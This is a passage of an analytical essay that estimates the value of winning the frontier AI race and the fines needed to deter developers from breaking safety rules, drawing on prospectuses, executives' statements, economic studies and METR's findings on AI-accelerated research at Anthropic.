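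A company that might go bankrupt can also expect to pay less than the face value of its contracts. If the invented company's $300 billion of debt were all for compute, it would expect to pay only $140 billion, because it would have only $100 billion to pay with if it lost the race. Suppliers bear some of the risk that Anthropic won't pay. In one $63 billion deal, Broadcom has guaranteed part of what the lenders are owed if Anthropic stops paying, and could lose up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

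### Which mistake executives would rather make

Executives have also said that they fear spending too little more than spending too much. On Alphabet's earnings call of 23 July 2024, Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told analysts that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the podcast *Access* in September 2025 that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in building too slowly. He worried that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might be possible in three years when Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five.

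His reasoning fits in a two-by-two table. Suppose building fast costs an extra $200 billion, which pays for itself if superintelligence arrives early and is wasted otherwise. Suppose also that if superintelligence arrives early, a company that built slowly sees its chance of winning fall by 20 percentage points.

| | Superintelligence arrives early | It arrives late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Build fast | The company keeps its chance of the prize | It wastes $200 billion |
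| Build slowly | It loses a fifth of the prize, on average | It wastes nothing |

If the chance of an early arrival is t, building fast is the better bet when

t × 20% × V > (1 − t) × $200 billion.

With even odds, V has to exceed $1 trillion, the invented company's prize. With a one in four chance it has to exceed $3 trillion, and with one in ten, $9 trillion. Zuckerberg gave no odds, and the 20 points are invented, so we can't infer any one of these figures from his remark. It does suggest that he has in mind a prize much larger than $200 billion, unless he is nearly sure that superintelligence is close.

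Pichai's remark implies a much smaller prize. He said on the same call that if Alphabet built too much, it could use the infrastructure elsewhere. If three quarters of the extra capacity found another use, the waste would be $50 billion, and at even odds a prize of $250 billion would be enough to justify the spending. Part of Alphabet's prize is also the search business it already has. Its managers concede that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as traditional search links, according to Finance.ua, so a rival that took its users could cost it a great deal. Avoiding that loss counts towards V just as new profit does. Both executives were defending their companies' budgets, which gave them a reason to make caution sound dangerous.

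### Herding and cheap capital

Sceptics doubt that the spending reflects a considered view of the prize. Managers may copy each other because an executive who is wrong along with everyone else is less likely to lose their job than one who is wrong alone. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) how managers who care about their reputations can ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments. Fear of missing out would have much the same effect.

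Cheap capital explains this spending less well than it did. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, almost as much as the $498 billion of cash their operations brought in, according to the Turkish market report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!*. Alphabet and Meta, which had spent more than $66 billion on share buybacks in the same months of 2025, bought back none. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after the third-quarter results, yet the companies' combined spending plans hardly changed. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late. Managers who keep spending when it costs them this much either believe the prize is large or are very afraid of falling behind.

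For Anthropic and the companies that build for it, the sceptics have a stronger case. A supplier with a firm contract can profit whoever wins, and Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes a venture capitalist who thinks infrastructure suppliers will make the most certain returns. IBTimes UK reports that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. When SpaceX, Google and Amazon build data centres because Anthropic has promised to rent them, their spending partly reflects Anthropic's belief in the prize, so the four companies' spending is not fully independent evidence of what the prize is worth.

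If managers are herding, their spending overstates the profit they expect from winning. But they would still hate to be the one who fell behind, and a fine would have to outweigh that as well as the expected profit. A fine smaller than G / p might be enough if every rival visibly obeyed the rule, because a manager who waited along with everyone else would not have to explain to shareholders why the company had fallen behind.

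## How much of the economy a winner could keep

Developers have also described the prize in prospectuses and interviews. Their figures, which measure the opportunity against the whole world economy, are far larger than anything investors have paid for. How much a winner could keep depends on what it could charge, for how long, and whether it had promised to share the proceeds.

### What developers claim

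In its prospectus, Anthropic values the work of knowledge workers at "more than $40 trillion in economic value globally in 2025", a passage quoted in Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1*. World output last year was $118 trillion, according to World Bank figures in Mint, so this work is equivalent to about a third of it. Anthropic describes its near-term opportunity as making these workers more productive and so adding to the $40 trillion, but doesn't claim that it will earn that much. It also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, which it thinks could be too low. Spread over six years, that would be less than $4 trillion a year, about a tenth of the $40 trillion.

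SpaceX claimed a total addressable market of $28.5 trillion when it went public. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) defines the term as the maximum revenue open to a company. AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of the total, including $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications", meaning software for businesses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*). The total is about a quarter of world output, even though SpaceX left out China and Russia.

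The advisory newsletter capefearadvisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, tried to rebuild each part of the total from the sources SpaceX lists. It traces the $22.7 trillion to a measurement of the whole digital economy, which is much broader than the software businesses buy. The $740 billion for satellite phone service equals $9.50 a month from about 6.5 billion devices, nearly every one outside China and Russia. Industry analysts expect satellite phone service to bring in 4% of that or less in 2030. SpaceX gives no year for its total, and warns elsewhere in the prospectus that its market estimates may be inaccurate.

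Both documents were written to sell shares, and a large market makes any company's current revenue look like a small start. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market when it went public in 2019, and reported revenue of about $44 billion for 2024, less than 1% of that. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* complains that each company has stretched the definition of its market until the number no longer limits anything. In Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*, Wall Street Journal reporters note that a market size is not a sales forecast, and that Anthropic's estimate is hard for others to verify.

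Sam Altman's grand idea is that OpenAI, where he is chief executive, will capture much of the world's wealth by building AGI and then redistribute it to the people, according to *Changing the world as we know it?*, Metz's 2023 profile of him in the New York Times. Altman "tossed out several figures": $100 billion, $1 trillion and $100 trillion. *CEO of OpenAI (ChatGPT) Sam Altman Interview*, by apicciano, quotes the part about money.

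The highest figure comes from an informal remark, so it would be unwise to base a fine on it, but it gives a sense of scale. If investors paid 20 times yearly profit, a company worth $100 trillion would have to earn $5 trillion a year, about 4% of world output. If the prize were that large, the hypothetical company's violation would be worth $1 trillion, and the required fine would be $10 trillion. Altman's plan to give the wealth away doesn't remove the motive, since whoever wins would decide who gets it. Metz also writes that money could mean something very different in such a world. An executive who believed that would have little reason to fear a fine.

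### From a market to a prize

Turning a market into a prize takes several steps, and each one makes the number smaller until the last:

prize = value of the work × share automated × price as a fraction of the wage × winner's market share × profit margin × earnings multiple

Suppose that AI takes over a quarter of the $40 trillion of knowledge work done each year, and that its makers charge a fifth of what people were paid to do it. They would then collect $2 trillion a year for $10 trillion of work. A winner with half of that market would have revenue of $1 trillion and, with a 30% margin, a profit of $300 billion. If investors pay 20 times annual profit for the company (an earnings multiple of 20), it would be worth $6 trillion.

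These inputs are invented and were chosen to make the result equal $6 trillion, the prize implied by Anthropic's value at its offer price and a 25% chance of winning. The match therefore does not confirm either number. The table shows the effect of moderate changes to the inputs. Its last row uses the invented company's other figures, which are a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning and a 10% probability of punishment.

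| Input | Cautious | Middle | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of knowledge work | $40 trillion | $40 trillion | $40 trillion |
| Share automated | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Price as a fraction of the wage | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Winner's market share | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Profit margin | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Earnings multiple | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Prize | $0.76 trillion | $6 trillion | $31 trillion |
| Required fine | $76 billion | $600 billion | $3.1 trillion |

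No input differs from its value in the middle column by more than 60%, yet the highest prize is about 40 times the lowest. The inputs probably aren't independent, so errors in some are less likely to cancel errors in others. Market share, price and margin would all be high for a company without serious rivals and low for one with many. The price also affects the share automated, because cheaper AI is worth using for more tasks.

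The formula overstates the prize in two ways. It counts everything the winner earns, including what it would have earned if it had lost. If that were a tenth of the market, the middle figure would fall from $6 trillion to $4.8 trillion. It also treats the profit as if it arrived today. For investors who want a return of 15% a year, a five-year wait would halve the $4.8 trillion to about $2.4 trillion.

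### How the inputs compare with the evidence

A quarter of the work is more than most of Anthropic's customers have handed over to AI so far. Cabot Wealth, an investment newsletter, reviewed the case studies in the prospectus. PayPal's sales staff save an average of 45 minutes a week, or 2% of a 40-hour week. Users at the International Rescue Committee save about an hour and a half (4%), and lawyers using Legora's legal software save 4.3 hours (11%). Salesforce reported a much larger gain in programming, where each developer's output rose by 151% in a year, so the same work now takes about 40% of the time. Anthropic picked these cases, so they are unlikely to be typical. They also describe the AI of 2026, while the value of winning depends on what a winner's AI could do years from now.

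The price is harder to check. Charging a fifth of the wage for a quarter of the work comes to 5% of knowledge workers' total pay. For an employee on $60,000, that is $3,000 a year, or $250 a month. The consultancy Accenture, a partner of Anthropic, has capped its spending on Claude at $29 a month per employee, according to Cabot Wealth, although staff can go over the limit if they charge the excess to a particular budget.

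Total spending on AI in the middle column is $2 trillion a year, which happens to be the revenue that the consultancy Bain thinks AI needs by 2030 to justify its spending on compute. Bain expects a shortfall of $800 billion, according to a June opinion piece in Fortune (2026) that argues against the AI companies' share offerings. The winner's $1 trillion of revenue would be about 15 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

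Margins are also lower than the 30% in the example. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out pay in shares and some charitable gifts, was minus 13% in the first quarter of 2026 and 19% in the second. It was 12% over the first nine months, which implies about 14% in the third quarter. A winner might earn more, because it would no longer have to outspend its rivals on research. If AI took over 15% of knowledge work at a tenth of the wage, and the winner's margin was 10%, the prize would be $600 billion, a tenth of the middle figure.

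### What innovators have usually kept

History suggests that inventors keep very little of what their inventions are worth. The Yale economist William Nordhaus examined profits and productivity in American business from 1948 to 2001 in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations and that nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices. In his estimate, an innovator starts with about 7% of the value, and the profit then wears away by about 20% a year as competitors catch up. If future benefits count for about 9% less with each year of delay, the two rates combine to

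7% × 9 / (9 + 20) = 2.2%.

The prize could be worth trillions of dollars even with this small capture share, the part of the value that the maker keeps as profit. The middle column already assumes a small share, with AI doing work worth $10 trillion a year, a twelfth of world output, and the winner making a profit of $300 billion, or 3%. At a multiple of 20, $10 trillion a year has a total value of $200 trillion. At Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2%, all AI developers together would keep $4.4 trillion of that, and a winner with half of it would be worth $2.2 trillion.

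How fast profits shrink matters more than the starting share, so much depends on how long a lead lasts. Investors who want a return of 5% a year would pay 20 times a steady annual profit, since 1 / 0.05 is 20. If the profit shrinks by 20% a year, the multiple falls to 1 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 4, and the same $300 billion is worth $1.2 trillion instead of $6 trillion.

Nordhaus called a later version of the paper *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*. An alchemist who found a cheap way to make gold could not keep selling it at the old price, because the new supply would lower it. The $40 trillion figure has the same weakness, because it values knowledge work at what it is worth while only people can do it, and AI that did the work cheaply would lower that value. Displaced workers might also accept less pay, which would limit what a developer could charge.

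There is an argument that AI will be an exception. Most inventors sell a tool, but AI that does a whole job competes with the worker, so its maker can set its price against a salary. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Fortune (2026) in August that Claude could be said to replace the work people do "end-to-end", which makes the market for such products essentially the labour market. A developer could also keep its best model to itself and use it to compete with its former customers in law, accounting or drug discovery, collecting those industries' profits as well as software fees. If AI sped up its own improvement, rivals might not catch up at the rate Nordhaus found.

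Brunicki doubted that Anthropic could keep a large share, however, because customers could turn to specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems. Falling prices support his view so far. The June opinion piece estimates that the price of running AI models falls 30% to 50% a year, and attributes this to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. At 40% a year, a price would fall to 8% of its starting level in five years. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found a much faster fall over an earlier period, with the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, dropping more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

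Developers' revenue has kept growing as prices for old capabilities have fallen, because customers move to better models as they appear. Some of the price drop also reflects lower costs, so it need not reduce margins. But a developer that wants to keep its price has to keep releasing better models and pay for the research out of its profit. For the prize to reach the bold column, the winner would need a lead that rivals could not close and customers who could not manage with last year's model. Developers who expect their AI to improve itself may believe they will have both.

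### Promises to share the prize

A developer could reduce what it would gain from winning by promising part of it to others. OpenAI did this in 2019, when its new for-profit arm capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap would matter only if the company were enormously successful, since an investor who put in $1 billion could still receive up to $100 billion.

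A tighter cap would reduce the gain from a violation. If the invented company's investors could receive no more than $500 billion in total, winning would be worth $400 billion more to them than losing, instead of $1 trillion, and one extra percentage point in the chance of winning would be worth $4 billion. A $40 billion fine with a 10% chance of punishment would be too small to offset that gain, because investors would bear the fine only if the company lost. If the company won, it would be worth $1.1 trillion, so it could pay the fine and still give investors their full $500 billion, and the nonprofit would bear the cost. The company would have a 79% chance of losing after the violation, so the fine would have to be about $51 billion.

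OpenAI has since abandoned its cap. In a letter to employees in May 2025, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong contenders. A restructuring completed that October gave investors and employees ordinary shares without a limit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. A tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion. Investors would have kept nothing above the old cap, but shareholders other than the foundation now keep about 74 cents of every dollar of value, however large the company becomes, until the foundation's extra shares dilute them. The restructuring therefore increased what investors would gain if OpenAI became extremely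 valuable, which is the outcome that matters most in a race.

Anthropic's structure doesn't limit profits either. A trust can appoint a majority of the company's directors, but Mint reports that the share giving the trust this power carries no claim on the company's value. The trust can prevent a violation only by choosing directors who would refuse to commit it.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a broader promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company that signed would commit, before anyone knew who would win, to giving away part of any extremely large profits. The share would rise as profits grew relative to world output. In one illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%.

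At today's world output of $118 trillion, the first threshold is $118 billion a year and the second is $1.18 trillion. The winner in the middle column, with $300 billion of profit, would give away about $1.8 billion a year, or less than 1%. The winner in the bold column, with about $1.25 trillion, would give away $24 billion, or 2%. Only a winner earning close to Altman's highest figure would give away a sizeable share. At $5 trillion a year, it would owe about $775 billion, or 15%. The clause would spread the benefits of an extreme success, but it would barely reduce the gain from a violation at any smaller prize.

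A steeper schedule would lower the required fine further. If the invented company had to give away half of its gains from winning, both its prize and the required fine would halve. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that companies would sign because the promise costs little when such profits seem unlikely. But a developer that thought it had a good chance of winning would expect to pay much more, so the companies with the most to gain from breaking the rules would also be the most reluctant to sign.

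## Whether the first to arrive takes everything

The $6 trillion prize in the middle column is based on the winner earning $300 billion a year almost indefinitely. If rivals caught up within a year, most of that money would go to them or stay with customers. The value of winning is the difference between what a developer would earn by coming first and by coming second, which is very large only if the lead lasts.

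### The gap between first and second

The invented company would be worth $1.1 trillion if it won and $100 billion if it lost. If the market instead had room for two companies and the runner-up were worth $900 billion, the prize for winning would shrink from $1 trillion to $200 billion. The required fine would fall from $100 billion to $20 billion, although the winner would be worth as much as before.

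How long the lead lasts matters just as much. Investors who want a 5% annual return would pay $1 trillion for an extra $50 billion of profit every year forever. The table shows what the same extra profit is worth if it stops sooner, and the fine needed in each case to deter the invented company's violation.

| How long the lead lasts | Prize | Required fine |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | $6.7 billion | $0.67 billion |
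| One year | $49 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Ten years | $390 billion | $39 billion |
| Forever | $1 trillion | $100 billion |

A company that doesn't know how long its lead would last has to average these rows. If it sees a one in ten chance of a permanent lead and otherwise expects seven weeks, the prize is $106 billion and the required fine is about $10.6 billion. Nearly all of the prize comes from the one in ten chance. Evidence that leads are usually short therefore barely shrinks the prize unless it also shows that a permanent lead is very unlikely.

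### How a lead could last

Developers talk most about AI that speeds up AI research. Even before selling its model, the company with the best one can use it to write code, run experiments and find improvements for the next model, so it may improve faster than companies with weaker models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026 and used its internal models to speed up its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

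Faster progress also makes a lead of the same length matter more. A company that is three months ahead is 1.2 times as capable as its rival if capabilities double every year, and eight times as capable if they double every month. At the faster rate, three months might be long enough for the leader to take most of the rival's customers.

Revenue can also extend a lead, because it pays for the compute to produce a better model, which then brings in more revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. But OpenAI's higher revenue did not protect its lead. In *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, Weber and Renbarger (2025) put annualized revenue at the start of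 2025 at about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $1 billion for Anthropic, and Anthropic's growth that year at about twice OpenAI's. By May 2026, investors valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI.

A company with lower sales can still buy compute if investors believe in it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that developers' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand.

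Customers and their data are another possible source of lock-in. Businesses build software around one developer's model, and their use of it produces data that the developer may be able to train on. In September 2025, a US judge ordered Google to share search data with smaller competitors because of a similar advantage. AI customers have switched quickly so far, though. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing for Anthropic. He blames models that users disliked while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Rivals can also train on a leader's outputs and so gain part of the benefit of its data.

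A lead could also become permanent through force. A government with far better AI than its enemies might use it to break into their computers, sabotage their training runs or win a war. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. An advantage in AI might be more tempting to use, since sabotage by software is quieter than bombing. But most of the benefit would go to the government, which could also take control of the company, so this possibility adds less to a company's profits than to its executives' sense of what is at stake.

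### Who believes in a permanent lead

In 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it told investors in a fundraising document that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to AIwire (2023), which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. "Anyone" may have meant newcomers rather than established rivals such as OpenAI. If so, Anthropic expected a small group of companies to pull ahead together, and winning meant being one of them.

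The position in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus is harder to determine. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. This is his summary, not the company's wording, and he has long warned about the danger of recursive self-improvement. The passages reporters have highlighted describe it mainly as a hazard. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company acknowledges that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate them, and that flaws passed from one model to the next could be "difficult to detect or remediate".

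In June 2026, Anthropic supported pausing development only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). A company that expected to catch up easily after pausing alone would have less reason to insist on this. But Anthropic may also think that a pause by one company would achieve nothing for safety, so the condition doesn't prove that it expects any lead to be permanent.

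Some of OpenAI's statements suggest that one project could pull far ahead, and others that many will compete. Its 2018 charter promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help. That promise makes most sense if one project might be clearly ahead at the end. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly. In 2025, he justified removing the cap on investors' profits by citing the large number of strong contenders. OpenAI still wants AI that can do AI research, however, and hopes to build a model that can work as a researcher by March 2028.

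Surveys have asked more about acceleration than about who would benefit from it. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). More than half thought there was at least a roughly even chance that, if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years. That could happen with one company far ahead or with all of them speeding up together.

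### How long leads have lasted

Leads have been short so far. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

The number of contenders has also grown since Anthropic's fundraising document. In September 2025, Weber and Renbarger described a wide-open contest among Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. They wrote that a year earlier it could have been described as a contest between Google and OpenAI, with Anthropic among the smaller players. Anthropic therefore reached its position because no company had secured a lasting lead before it caught up. The document's prediction concerned the years after 2026, so this turnover hasn't disproved it.

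Open-weight models limit what even a clear leader can charge. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A customer who can wait three months has little reason to pay a high price now. Todd expects this competition to hold prices below what the models are worth to their users. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

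Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), also describe fierce competition but doubt it will last. Training a model has a very large fixed cost, serving one more customer costs little, and the same model can do many different jobs. This favours the biggest companies, and Korinek and Vipra see a risk that the market will tip towards one or a few of them. If three companies came to dominate, the gap between first and third might be modest and the gap between third and fourth huge. A company at risk of coming fourth would then have the strongest motive to break a rule.

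The count of 17 changes covers only released models. A company can take the lead by releasing a model a month before a stronger rival finishes its own, even if its research was never ahead. Companies may also keep their best models internal. Seven weeks may therefore be a poor guide to how long a real technical lead lasts.

### Whether AI research has begun to accelerate

People who expect a permanent lead can accept all of this history, because until recently human researchers did nearly all the work. They changed jobs and read each other's papers, and a better model did not make its owner much better at research. If AI takes over the research, the lead may stop changing hands. The outcome would then depend on how much a better model helps its owner build the next one.

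Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong that effect would have to be for progress to keep speeding up even if a developer stopped adding researchers and chips. In simplified form, their condition is

return on research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return on research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5 on the Epoch index, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. Each extra point must then raise research productivity by about 15% for the product to reach one. They estimate the actual figure at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which makes the product roughly 0.6. Seven extra points at 9% each nearly double research productivity, but it would have to triple to keep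 progress going at the same rate.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its inputs are uncertain enough to reverse the result. By one estimate they cite, the efficiency of the whole training process grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. The return on research would then be about two, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would already exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return on it is lower and the threshold higher. They also find that the 9% has been rising.

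Even a loop too weak to sustain itself can widen a lead. At a product of 0.6, a company with twice its rival's people and chips would eventually have algorithms about five times as efficient, rather than twice as efficient without the loop. This assumes that the rival can't copy anything and that the figures stay constant, though they probably won't. Progress could stall if AI improved only some parts of the process, or if efficiency reached a limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

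Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which earn money elsewhere. AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving nearly as fast at law or medicine. A developer could then have a runaway lead in research but a much smaller one in revenue, and the value of the prize would depend on the revenue lead.

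The best evidence from inside a company comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's test scores, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

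The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. That drop would be expected if part of Anthropic's progress was catching up with its rivals. A more general change in the technology may also explain some of Anthropic's progress. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several companies make such models, so this kind of acceleration doesn't favour any one of them.

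Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect than the test scores show. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Even if they are right about their own work, Anthropic's models are improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before, so most of the extra output isn't turning into better models. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but the gap between the two figures suggests that something other than staff time, such as compute for experiments, already limits progress.

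Anthropic warned in an amended version of its prospectus that it could soon reach its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, about twice the pace it would expect without a large contribution from AI, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

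Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, called the causes of the speed-up "commercially sensitive" and worried about giving others a "road map". If a rival could follow that road map, Anthropic's advantage rests partly on secrets and will last only as long as the company can keep them.

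*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which leaks like these determine who benefits. When companies' improvements spread to each other, the field as a whole can begin to accelerate by itself even though no single company could do so alone, and the laggards would speed up along with the leader. Progress in the model can also be rapid without feeding on itself, and it can begin to feed on itself before anyone sees it speed up, so METR's 1.9 is not enough to tell whether a runaway lead has begun.

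In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz takes the same findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate gives reason to doubt that, but it dates from September, before METR's findings, and the strength of the loop is changing too fast for it to be reassuring. The prize can also grow without executives being sure of a permanent lead. If METR's results persuaded the managers in the earlier example that the chance of one was one in four rather than one in ten, the prize would rise from $106 billion to $255 billion, and the required fine from about $10.6 billion to $25.5 billion.

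### Owners of several rivals

Some investors would gain little from any one company's victory, because they own shares in several contenders. Google and Microsoft both bought shares in Anthropic's private sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Google also trains rival models, and Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of the invented company and 3% of its main rival, and the extra percentage point gained by the violation comes entirely from that rival. If the prize is the same for both companies, the fund gains $500 million on one holding and loses $300 million on the other, but still bears 5% of any fine. A fine of $40 billion would make the violation a losing bet for this fund, compared with $100 billion for a shareholder who owns only the violator. A fund with equal stakes in both companies would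 gain nothing from the violation, so any fine would leave it worse off.

A developer's stake in a rival has a smaller effect. The State of AI, an industry website, puts Google's share of Anthropic at about 14%. If Google broke a rule and gained entirely at Anthropic's expense, that stake would reduce its gain, and the fine needed to deter it, by only about 14%.

Common ownership helps only if managers act in the interests of shareholders who also own rivals. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, found some evidence that they do. It estimated that American air fares were 3% to 7% higher because the same investors owned competing airlines, though other economists have disputed the result. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei and his six co-founders have most of the control. They own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion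 at the offer price, and Mowshowitz expects them to run it indefinitely through a special class of share. If the invented company's founders also owned 10%, the violation would be worth $1 billion to them, with no loss on a rival's shares to offset it.

Contracts between rivals can have a similar effect to shared ownership. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is running, which it expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. SpaceX therefore profits from Anthropic's growth, even though its Grok models compete with Claude. A company convinced that the winner would take everything would probably not rent computers to a rival, unless it badly needed the money or no longer expected to win. The contract also lets SpaceX back out from early 2027.

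## What one violation adds to the chance of winning

A single violation only improves a developer's chance of winning, so the fine has to outweigh the added chance times the value of the prize, d × V. Suppose a company values winning at $6 trillion, the figure implied by Anthropic's offer price and a 25% chance of winning, and a violation raises its chance by five percentage points. The gain is 5% of $6 trillion, or $300 billion. A fine that matched the whole prize would be twenty times too high.

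The table shows the gain for four values of d. The violations are guesses at what might produce each value, and the last column assumes that the authorities punish one violation in ten.

| Added chance (d) | What it might stand for | Gain if the prize is $1 trillion | Gain if the prize is $6 trillion | Required fine for the $6 trillion prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | Skipping a safety test that takes a day | $1 billion | $6 billion | $60 billion |
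| 1 point | Using a new model to build its successor nine days too early | $10 billion | $60 billion | $600 billion |
| 5 points | Starting a training run six weeks too early | $50 billion | $300 billion | $3 trillion |
| 25 points | A hidden training run that gains eight months while rivals obey a pause | $250 billion | $1.5 trillion | $15 trillion |

Nobody has measured d for any real violation. The race happens only once, so nobody can see how it would have gone if a company had obeyed. A developer that had worked out the value of a shortcut would also have little reason to publish it. Models of races can at least show what d depends on.

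### Turning a head start into percentage points

Most of the rules in question delay a developer, so violating one saves time. Suppose that two companies are equally likely to win, and that the gap between their finishing times follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year, so the gap is under a year about two thirds of the time. If one company gains six weeks, it also wins the cases where it would otherwise have finished less than six weeks late. Those are just under 5% of cases, so d is about five percentage points. The guesses in the table above come from the same calculation.

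The result depends heavily on the one-year figure, which is invented. This table gives d, in percentage points, for three sizes of gap.

| Head start | Typical gap of three months | Typical gap of one year | Typical gap of three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Six weeks | 18 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 90 days | 34 | 10 | 3 |

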